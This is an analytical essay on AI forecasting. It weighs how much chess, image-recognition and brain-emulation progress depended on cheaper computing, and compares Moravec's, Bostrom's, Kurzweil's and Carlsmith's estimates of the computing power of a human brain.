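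Deep Blue needed more than speed to beat Kasparov in 1997. An earlier version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, had lost to him 4 to 2 in 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but it judged the search already good enough and spent most of the next year on the evaluation function. With advice from grandmasters, it increased the number of chess features the chips could recognise from about 6,400 to over 8,000.

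In early 1997, a hardware bug accidentally tested the value of that knowledge by slowing a single chess chip to about the speed of the fastest commercial program on a PC. The chip still won all ten games against two leading commercial programs. Hsu concluded that it was at least 200 rating points stronger, and since the speeds were similar, most of the advantage must have come from better evaluation and a better-designed search.

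### How much of the progress was software?

Grace found that chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that roughly half of the gain came from hardware. She considered the estimates very noisy. Across the six areas she studied, including Go, factoring large numbers and physics simulation, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

Old programs still run, so researchers can test the contributions of software and hardware separately. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) simulated slower computers by limiting the number of positions that a modern program, Stockfish 8, could search. The program played at Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, about the speed of a desktop computer from 1994. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue is more than 40,000 times as high. The exact year is uncertain because the simulation gave the program as much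 memory as a modern computer would, but an error of a few years would hardly matter given such a large difference in speed.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tests how much a modern computer improves an old chess program. The program, Rebel 6, was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium, 1,215 points below Stockfish 13 on a modern machine. Running Rebel on the modern machine let it search about 200 times as many positions but raised its rating by only 274 points. By this measure, hardware accounts for 23% of the progress and software for 77%.

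Changing the software first gives a different split. Stockfish 8 on the 1994 desktop is about 435 points stronger than Rebel was on similar hardware, so the new software accounts for 36% of the gap and the faster machine for 64%. This comparison is rough because it mixes two versions of Stockfish and several rating lists, but it explains why estimates of the hardware share differ so much. A modern program gains more from a fast computer than an old program does, so the two contributions multiply, and no single percentage is correct.

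Some of the software progress also depended on cheap hardware. Developers now improve chess programs by having them play enormous numbers of test games, which nobody could have afforded in 1994. Although the 1994 desktop was fast enough to run a champion-level program, it would not have been much help in developing one.

### AlexNet and the long wait for neural networks

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between simple units. By the end of the 1980s, researchers already had the two main ideas behind the image-recognition systems of the 2010s. Backpropagation calculates how to change each connection to reduce the network's errors, and convolution applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs combined the two in a network that read handwritten digits, training it on about 7,300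 images.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained a neural network, AlexNet, to classify ordinary photographs. It had 60 million adjustable parameters. In that year's ImageNet competition, which asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, their entry failed to include the right answer among its five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games, which sold for about $500 each.

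Cheaper hardware made the largest measurable difference. AI Impacts estimates that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every four years during this period. At that rate, the computing power of the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet would have cost around half a billion dollars in 1989. No university laboratory had such a budget, and no company had a reason to spend so much on labelling photographs. Video game players paid for the cards' development, so AI researchers got special-purpose hardware without financing it. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10^17 FLOP, which would cost about 50 cents today.

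No one could have bought the data in 1989 at any price. ImageNet's organisers collected photographs from the web and paid people online to label them. The competition's training set had 1.2 million images, more than 160 times as many as LeCun's set of digit images. A network as large as AlexNet would have memorised a small set of images.

The Toronto team also used several newer techniques. One was a simpler rule for how strongly a unit responds to its inputs, which made training about six times faster in one of the team's tests, a small gain next to the half-million-fold fall in the price of computing. Another technique, dropout, switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Its benefit is harder to compare with that of cheaper hardware, because dropout reduced memorisation, which more computation would not have fixed. All three ingredients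 were necessary, so dividing the credit into percentages makes little sense.

Better techniques became more important after 2012. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 well-known image-recognition models and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in about seven years. At the rate Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured, GPU price-performance rose only about sevenfold over a similar period. Epoch AI cautions that the 44-fold figure depends heavily on which benchmark and target score are used.

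In 1989, it would have been hard to predict from the price trend that the method would become practical in 2012. The method existed, but nobody knew how large a network or how many images it would need to recognise ordinary photographs. Misjudging the computing required by a factor of a thousand would have moved the predicted date by 12 years.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Neural networks were not the only AI programs that ran on modest machines. Moravec found that the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while the power of computers in general grew a hundred-thousand-fold. Researchers moved to cheaper machines as prices fell:

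| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1 or PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Funding fell after the early AI programs disappointed their sponsors, and a growing number of research groups shared what remained. Researchers also liked having a computer to themselves, and some believed the early machines should have been powerful enough. The computing power available to each AI program started to grow only after 1990, when there was no cheaper kind of machine to move to. It reached 30 million instructions per second (MIPS) by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

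In the waiting-time formula, this means the budget per program shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper, so the gap between the computing a method needed and what researchers could run never closed. A forecaster in 1960 who correctly predicted the 1990 price of computing would still have greatly overestimated how much computing AI programs would have.

Chess was an exception to the freeze because it gave computer companies good publicity. They lent their fastest machines to chess programmers and designed special hardware for them. Oil exploration and intelligence work also used the largest computers, because the results were worth the money.

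Moravec concluded that AI improves at the same pace as its researchers' hardware. The hardware figures are more convincing than this conclusion, because when AI and its hardware both stagnated, the field might also have lacked ideas.

### Does hardware set the pace?

In March 1998, the economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec on this point in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, 1998). He argued that if the speed of each researcher's computer determined progress, sponsors could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest.

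Moravec replied that giving all the equipment to 1% of the laboratories would give each of them a hundred times the computing power, putting them about seven years ahead. His example assumed 1,000 researchers, computers that halve in price every year, and a target of 100 million MIPS, his estimate for matching the human brain. With ordinary workstations, the researchers reach the target in year 20. If the sponsor keeps only 125 researchers and spends the savings on hardware, they reach it in year 17, or in year 14 if the sponsor keeps only ten.

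However, Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in 14 years, because progress depends partly on luck and ten people can try only so many things. He thereby conceded much of Hanson's point, since if a small team with a fast computer would fail for lack of ideas, progress depends on more than hardware. Hanson replied that the model needed a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of people and machines would produce, but neither of them had one.

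Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of evidence. Moravec's examples of progress keeping up with hardware were chess, speech, handwriting and image analysis. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need too much computation. They worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much knowledge their programs contained, and there was no obvious reason for faster chips to speed up progress on those. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of knowledge, but did not explain how a faster computer would supply the knowledge.

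Language models acquire their knowledge by training on huge amounts of text, so Moravec turned out to be right that the problems Hanson described as limited by knowledge need a great deal of computation. But training these models also required network designs that did not exist in 1998, as well as text from the web, so Hanson was right to doubt that hardware alone would be enough.

### The bitter lesson and its weak points

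Sutton based the bitter lesson partly on the same history. He argued that building human knowledge into a program helps at first, but later stops producing gains and even hinders progress. Besides chess and Go, he cited speech recognition, where statistical methods in the 1970s beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision, where neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

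Deep Blue is a less clear example than Sutton suggests, because chess programs stopped relying on human knowledge only gradually. The machine relied on massive search, but it also used 8,000 chess features with mostly hand-tuned weights, a book of about 4,000 opening positions chosen mainly by a grandmaster, and statistics from 700,000 grandmaster games. Campbell and colleagues wrote that the victory was "not the result of any one factor".

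The methods that use computation well are also human inventions. Alpha-beta pruning came from someone's insight into games, and convolution works because an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems build in such assumptions but considers them minimal. That is fair in comparison with older vision programs, but even a minimal assumption can take decades to find, and leaving this out is a serious omission for a forecaster.

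In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts that general methods keep winning but asks where Sutton's bitter lesson stops applying. He suggests that identifying its limits could produce a new and different bitter lesson. Sutton's examples are all problems with either a clear measure of success, such as winning a game, or a large supply of data to learn from. Problems with neither may benefit much less from extra computation. His examples are also all successes, and failed attempts to solve a problem with more computation would be easy to forget.

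The lesson also depends on how much cheaper computing gets soon after a typical research project ends. At the 1985–1995 rate, a dollar bought about 40 times as much computation after five years. At the 32% annual growth in computation per dollar that Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured for GPUs, a dollar buys four times as much after five years. Built-in knowledge should therefore stay useful for longer now, unless spending grows fast enough to make up the difference, as it has for language models.

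As advice on which methods to develop, the bitter lesson has held up well, but it gives a forecaster no date for a breakthrough.

### Measuring the share of computing power in five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) tried to measure the contribution of computing directly in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. For each of five fields, they collected records of performance and the computing power used, and fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power.

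| Field | Effect of ten times the computing power | Variation explained by computing power | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error 0.30–0.36 °F smaller | 73–94% | 18–22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 33 |

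In every field, each further step of improvement required multiplying the computing power. If computing prices stopped falling, each step would multiply the cost too.

The percentages in the third column probably exaggerate the role of hardware. Software and hardware improved over the same years, so the effect estimated by fitting a line to computing power alone also includes much of the improvement in software. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this by crediting computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They cite experiments in which weather forecasters got better results by running the same model for longer, and the large sums that organisations paid for faster machines. This evidence shows that computing power helps, but not that it caused 88% of the progress in chess.

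Tests that hold the software fixed only partly support the chess figure. Belle gained about 260 points from ten times the work, which supports it, at least for weaker programs. Rebel gained only about 120 points for each tenfold increase. Deep Blue also gained less than the trend would suggest. It searched 180 times as fast as Deep Thought, its 1988 predecessor, and had better chess knowledge, but Hsu put its performance against Kasparov only about 225 points above Deep Thought's rating. Six games are too few for an accurate rating, but these results all fit Ken Thompson's finding that strong programs gain less from extra search depth.

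The evidence is uneven in the other fields. Only five of around 200 papers on protein folding gave enough information to estimate the computation used, and two of the five were versions of AlphaFold, whose neural networks were a new approach to the problem. The oil result comes from one company, after Thompson and colleagues rejected the data for three others. Go has the most data and the smallest share of improvement attributed to computing power, which makes sense because new methods greatly improved Go programs. One of these was Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, which judges a position by playing out many games from it at random.

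### When the price trend gives the right date

The trend in computing prices best predicts when a method will become practical if the method is fully specified before anyone can afford to run it. In oil exploration, for example, geologists knew the equations for how seismic waves travel through rock, but in the late 1970s solving them in three dimensions took too much computation. By 1982 companies could do it. Wells drilled with three-dimensional surveys succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 30–35% without them. Weather forecasters also knew the physics and could calculate how much computation a finer grid would need. Doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much.

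AI methods have rarely been specified well enough to need only cheaper computing. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut thought it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used at least 7,500 times as much computing power as the chess computer Deep Blue, but it also used neural networks and self-play.

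Deep Blue and AlphaGo each won when a wealthy company spent far more than usual on hardware. The cost of chess hardware peaked with Deep Blue and then fell, and the cost of Go hardware reached a new peak with AlphaGo. The price of computing for an ordinary buyer is therefore a poor guide to when a method will first succeed.

Deep Blue's speed was also a poor guide to when ordinary computers would play chess at a similar level. Nearly twenty years after its 1997 match with Kasparov, an eight-core PC could search perhaps 28 million positions a second, according to Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers*, still several times fewer than Deep Blue. Desktop computers took more than two decades to match Deep Blue's speed. But in 2003 Deep Junior drew a match with Kasparov on a general-purpose computer with about a hundredth of Deep Blue's effective speed, and by 2009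 a program on a mobile phone was playing at grandmaster level.

Special hardware has often failed to make AI methods practical sooner. In the exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled that robotics laboratories repeatedly built cheap special-purpose computers for vision. These took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less. Moravec's own programs never got more than about 40 MIPS out of a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, while the workstation on his desk delivered 20. Deep Blue's chips succeeded because their advantage over ordinary processors was a factor of thousands, too large a gap to close in the three years it took to design the first version.

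A larger budget or a specialized chip saves more years of waiting when computing prices fall slowly. In 1998, Moravec thought computing power was doubling every year. At that rate, a budget 100 times larger saves about seven years. At Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate for GPUs, it saves about 16. A chip that is 3,000 times better at one method would now save about 28 years instead of 13.

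## When does hardware equal to a human brain become affordable?

Nobody knows how much computation most untried AI methods need, so some forecasters base their estimates on the human brain. Brains already do what a general AI would have to do, so a computer that matched a brain's processing should be fast enough, given the right program. Moravec made the best-known forecast of this kind in 1998, predicting that such a computer would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

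### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs do some of the same work. The calculation has three steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each reports an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. At ten images a second, that makes 10 million detections a second.
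2. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The third step, which scales by volume, is the least reliable. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (100 billion against 100 million), so scaling by neurons gives 1 million MIPS, less than Deep Blue's speed at chess. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, considered scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use. The factors ranged from 1,000 to a million. Multiplying Moravec's retina figure by them gives 10^12 to 10^15 operations a second.

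Moravec probably underestimated the retina's work in the second step. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict its output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this estimate little weight because the networks may use far more computation than the task requires.

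Moravec thought chess supported the estimate. Deep Blue, at 3 million MIPS, had about a thirtieth of the brain's estimated power and played about as well as Kasparov, so the estimate fits if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called that plausible but had no separate evidence for it. In Hippke's later experiment, a modern program played at Kasparov's level on 68 MIPS, which would put the fraction below one in a million. The chess results are therefore compatible with almost any estimate of the brain's power.

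### The $1,000 test

In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS and cost tens of millions of dollars. Moravec expected their successors to reach 100 million MIPS within a decade, but doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when people were plentiful and cheap. He thought such machines would be worth building for everyday use only once they cost less than people, which he took to mean about $1,000 for the computer acting as the brain.

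A threshold of $1,000 is very strict, because an employer would pay much more than that for a machine that could do someone's job for years. If the threshold were $100,000 and computing got ten times cheaper every five years, the hardware would become affordable ten years sooner.

Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 is about $2,000 today. An H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit FLOP/s and cost $26,000 in 2025, so 10^14 FLOP/s cost $2,600. The same computing power costs about $1,500 with the GB200 and $1,100 with the GB300, based on Epoch AI's price-performance figures. The forecast therefore came true when the GB200 went on sale in late 2024, counting only chip prices.

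However, chip prices alone are generous to Moravec, who was predicting the price of a home computer:

| Hardware | Arithmetic | Price of 10^14 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 chip, 2025 | Low-precision | $1,100 |
| GB200 chip, late 2024 | Low-precision | $1,500 |
| H100 chip, 2025 | 16-bit | $2,600 |
| Server with eight B300 chips, late 2026 | 16-bit | $4,300–6,700 |
| RTX PRO 6000 workstation card, March 2025 | 32-bit | $6,900 |
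| H100 chip, 2025 | 32-bit | $39,000 |

The server row is based on the US prices of $770,000 to $1.2 million reported during the shortage, and on the assumption that a B300 is about as fast as a B200 at 16-bit work. On that basis, a complete machine still costs two to three times too much. If price-performance keeps growing tenfold every 5.8 years, such a machine would become affordable in 2028 or 2029, within the decade Moravec predicted.

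Low-precision arithmetic is also a narrower ability than the one Moravec measured. MIPS measures how fast an ordinary processor runs general-purpose instructions, while an AI chip reaches its peak speed only when multiplying large blocks of numbers. Substituting one measure for the other is reasonable for the retina, because finding edges means repeating the same simple arithmetic across an image. Whether it is reasonable for the rest of the brain depends on what kind of program turns out to work.

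Memory is a bigger problem for the forecast. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, or 100 million megabytes in total. He expected computers to have that much because they had always had about one megabyte of memory per MIPS. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding 100 trillion bytes takes 1,250 of them, which cost $32 million. Slower memory is much cheaper, and one byte per synapse is only a guess, but the old ratio clearly no longer holds. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares a leading supercomputer of 2004 with one of 2024. Processing speed rose about 42,400-fold, but memory only 540-fold.

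### The right decade from the wrong trend

Progress in computing slowed down after the late 1990s, although Moravec had believed it was speeding up. By his figures, computing power had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s, and he saw signs in the graph that doubling times would get even shorter.

Moravec's prediction of "the 2020s" held up partly because it left room for a substantial slowdown in the growth of computing power. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS required a 200,000-fold increase, or nearly 18 doublings. Doubling every year would have achieved this by about 2016. Doubling every 18 months gives a date of 2024, and even doubling every 22 months gives 2030.

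The other reason is that the hardware changed. At Coyle and Hampton's rates for ordinary processors, 500 MIPS in 1998 would have grown to only about 130,000 by 2022, nearly 800 times too few. Muehlhauser and Rieber's faster rates would still leave a large shortfall. GPUs and lower-precision numbers made up the difference, and Moravec predicted neither. He expected help from single-electron transistors and quantum dots, which played no part. A forecaster who correctly predicted the slowdown in ordinary processors, but not the switch to GPUs, would have done worse than Moravec.

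### Other estimates of the same brain

Most other estimates count signals in the whole brain instead of scaling up from one part of it. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per synapse per second and 5 bits per signal, which he rounded to 10^17 operations a second. He used this as an upper bound and Moravec's estimate of 10^14 as a lower bound.

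Bostrom's dates were for the world's best supercomputer, with no $1,000 limit. If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, it would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed 10^14 by October 2005, and Japan's Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, had reached 4 × 10^17 by 2020. In a later essay, *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom assumed a slower doubling, every two years, and still expected the upper figure before 2019.

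The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave two estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. As *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains, he multiplied 10^16 synaptic events a second by 1,000 calculations each to get 10^19 calculations a second for a full simulation, but thought 10^16 would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations a second by around 2020. In 2025 that much computing power cost about $110,000 in GB300 chips, so the forecast was still off by a factor of nearly 70 after allowing for inflation. Kurzweil and Moravec both relied on an accelerating trend, but Kurzweil's requirement was 100 times larger and his date was earlier, so any slowdown would make his forecast wrong.

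Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and produced a wider range. His main calculation assumes neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, far below Bostrom's 100. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which he thought would probably cover learning too. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed.

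He also considered physical limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and by Landauer's principle an ideal computer with that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Several experts thought it very unlikely that matching the brain would take more than this, although it isn't a strict ceiling, because the brain need not work by operations that resemble FLOP.

All of these figures are estimates of what would be enough, which may be far more than the minimum. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough to build a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer.

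The next table applies Moravec's test, at $2,000 in today's money, to each estimate. The dates are based on GB300 prices at the end of 2025 and on the cost of computing falling tenfold every 5.8 to 8.2 years.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Chip cost in 2025 | Year the cost reaches $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end | 10^13 | $110 | Already passed |
| Moravec | 10^14 | $1,100 | 2024 |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | $11,000 | 2030–2032 |
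| Kurzweil, functional equivalence | 10^16 | $110,000 | 2036–2040 |
| Bostrom's upper bound and Carlsmith's high end | 10^17 | $1.1 million | 2042–2048 |

Published estimates vary even more than this. AI Impacts (2015) found figures from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, a range of 16 orders of magnitude. At the same rates of progress, the lowest and highest figures give dates 93 to 131 years apart. Uncertainty about the brain's computing power therefore affects the date much more than uncertainty about chip prices does.

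### Copying the brain instead of matching it

Much of the disagreement arises because some estimates are for simulating the brain's neurons and others are for reproducing what those neurons accomplish. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions a second allows only 1,000 per neuron, too few to simulate a real one. He assumes very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. Programmers would have to understand those groups well enough to write such programs.

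Whole brain emulation comes closest to producing a human mind by pure brute force, because it would not require most of that understanding. Researchers would scan a brain, record its parts and connections, and have a computer calculate how each part affects the others. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe a trade-off between knowledge and computation. A more detailed simulation requires less knowledge of what brain circuits are for, but more operations.

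Nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need. The roadmap lists 11 levels, from abstract modules down to quantum mechanics, and most experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford expected the required level to be between 4 and 6. The table gives the roadmap's dates for when $1 million would buy enough speed, and what that speed cost in H100s in 2025. The earlier date in each pair comes from extending the trend for supercomputers, and the later one from the trend for ordinary computers.

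| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Forecast for $1 million | Cost in 2025, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2008–2023 | $390,000 |
| 4. Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | $390 million |
| 5. Electrical activity within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | $3.9 trillion |
| 6. As level 5, with chemical concentrations | 10^25 | 2044–2087 | $3.9 quadrillion |

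The level 4 figure seems to contain an error. The roadmap assumes 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to 10^19 FLOP per second, not 10^18. Correcting the figure would delay the date by the time it takes for the cost of computing to fall tenfold.

The costs are based on 32-bit arithmetic because, according to the 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, brain simulation cannot use the tensor cores that give AI chips their highest speeds. Without them, an H100 reaches 67 trillion FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak. The optimistic forecast that level 4 would become affordable in 2019 was wrong. But if costs keep falling at recent rates, $1 million in 2008 money would buy 10^18 FLOP/s between about 2039 and 2045, close to the cautious forecast of 2042.

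Newer estimates fall between levels 4 and 5. Zanichelli and colleagues calculated the requirements for a model that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and includes short-term changes in synapses. In the 2026 essay, the figure for simulating a human brain in real time is 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, with synapses accounting for 98% of the computation. If that figure is correct, the simulation would require about 200,000 H100s.

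The basic simulation method updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, although most neurons fire once a second or less, so nearly all the updates change nothing. Calculating only when a signal arrives, along with other savings, cuts the requirement to between 3 × 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. Memory then becomes the bottleneck, since the state of all the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. One emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, according to the essay. The lower end looks optimistic, because 3 petabytes would fill the memory of 37,500 H100s unless the data could be compressed. These figures are also rough because an AI model wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations.

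Buying 10,000 to 40,000 H100s would cost between $260 million and $1 billion, at least 100,000 times the $2,600 for Moravec's 10^14 FLOP/s. That ratio is roughly how many times more we would pay because we don't understand how the brain works. Even this emulation would leave out glial cells, which support neurons and may affect their signals, and most of the brain's chemistry. The model of Zanichelli and colleagues also lacks long-term changes in synapses, so it could not form new memories.

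The largest computers can already run simulations of this size. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a human-scale model that ran on 14,000 GPUs in 2024. Futurism reports that researchers showed the German supercomputer JUPITER, which has 24,000 Nvidia chips, could run a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, as many as the human cerebral cortex. These networks have roughly the right number of neurons and connections, but they are not copies of any particular person's brain. Biologically detailed simulations have got as far as a mouse cortex, which researchers simulated on the supercomputer Fugaku, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human brain.

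*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware, as the main barrier to brain emulation. Mapping a neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 in the first complete map of a worm's nervous system and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The price would have to fall to around $1 per neuron to bring the total near $100 billion.

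The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of how much cheap hardware helps. Scientists have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades, and a single modern GPU can easily run a model of its nervous system. They still have no faithful emulation, and the most advanced model reproduces basic movements but cannot learn. If hardware were the main obstacle, researchers would have emulated the worm long ago.

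### Running a program and finding one

Moravec's threshold is the price of running a finished program. Someone must first write the program or train it, and training takes far more computation. A machine running at 10^14 FLOP/s would need about 32,000 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Carlsmith also notes that the hardware to run a system can be available while the computation and data to train it are still far from available. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used the brain estimates in a separate study of training requirements.

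Moravec anticipated part of this. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer, that would train programs and copy them into many robots. But even one of these supercomputers would take 32 years to complete the same run, so the method that eventually worked for language models needed much more concentrated computing power than he expected.

Bostrom's 1998 paper forecast hardware successfully, but knowledge of the brain progressed more slowly than it predicted. Bostrom made what he called a wild guess that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know the brain's basic principles well enough to use them in a computer. Brain-inspired programs did not reach human-level intelligence when the hardware arrived. In a 2008 postscript, after hardware had passed the lower threshold, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

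Defenders of the hardware approach can reply that cheap computers make the right program easier to find, because more people can afford to try. At 1998 supercomputer prices, a machine with 100 million MIPS would have cost several hundred million dollars. By 2025, a laboratory with $1 million could buy enough H100s to match nearly 400 such machines, counting only the cost of the chips. For example, a university group built AlexNet from decades-old ideas on cheap gaming chips.

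This reply gives a good reason to expect more progress after the threshold than before it. Bostrom argued similarly that the AI research of the 1970s could not have reached human level, since its computers had about the power of an insect brain. But human-level AI need not arrive by any particular date after the threshold is passed. The number of experiments a laboratory can afford depends on the cost of training each candidate system, which can be vastly more than the cost of running it. Nobody knows how many candidates researchers would have to try.

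## When could a computer rerun the evolution of intelligence?

Evolution produced the human brain by trial and error, so it gives a rough idea of how many candidates a search for intelligence might need. Genetic algorithms imitate this process in software. They score a population of candidate programs on some task, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat. On a large enough computer, such a search might produce intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. The date when this happened would then depend almost entirely on the price of computing.

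Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, turned this idea into a formal argument:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process to produce.
3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of evolution's search on a human timescale.
4. Genetic algorithms will therefore produce human-level intelligence before long.

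Evolution produced human intelligence, but establishing whether it needed extraordinary luck is harder than it looks. Whether computers will be fast enough to rerun the process depends on how many operations it took.

### Counting the neurons

Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody needs to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. Shulman and Bostrom start with the first nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. They count neurons because testing the candidates usually takes most of the computation in a genetic algorithm, and testing a brain means letting it develop, learn and act.

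The world has about 10^19 insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10^24 neurons, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since the people alive before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them. To simulate a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year, a computer would have to be 10^34 times as fast as one that can simulate a single neuron in real time.

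The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and dividing the neuron into many compartments multiplies this by 1,000 to 10,000. Models that treat groups of neurons as units take only 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron.

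Shulman and Bostrom give the resulting range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a thousand times too low. At 1 FLOP/s per neuron, it would be 10^34 FLOP/s. A figure of 10^31 would mean simulating each neuron with one operation every 17 minutes.

The correction supports their conclusion that even a century of Moore's law would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s would take about 100 years, 10^34 would take 121, and 10^44 would take 188.

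The largest machines have since grown much faster than that. Epoch AI (2026) puts the biggest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is over 100,000 times the K computer's speed, while Moore's law at the 2012 pace would have made machines about 170 times faster. Much of the difference comes from bigger budgets and less precise arithmetic. Colossus 2 is still almost 13 orders of magnitude too slow.

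### From operations to a date

A year at 10^34 FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 15 million H100 equivalents. Running at full speed, all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026 would need about 670 billion years to do that much computation, nearly fifty times the age of the universe.

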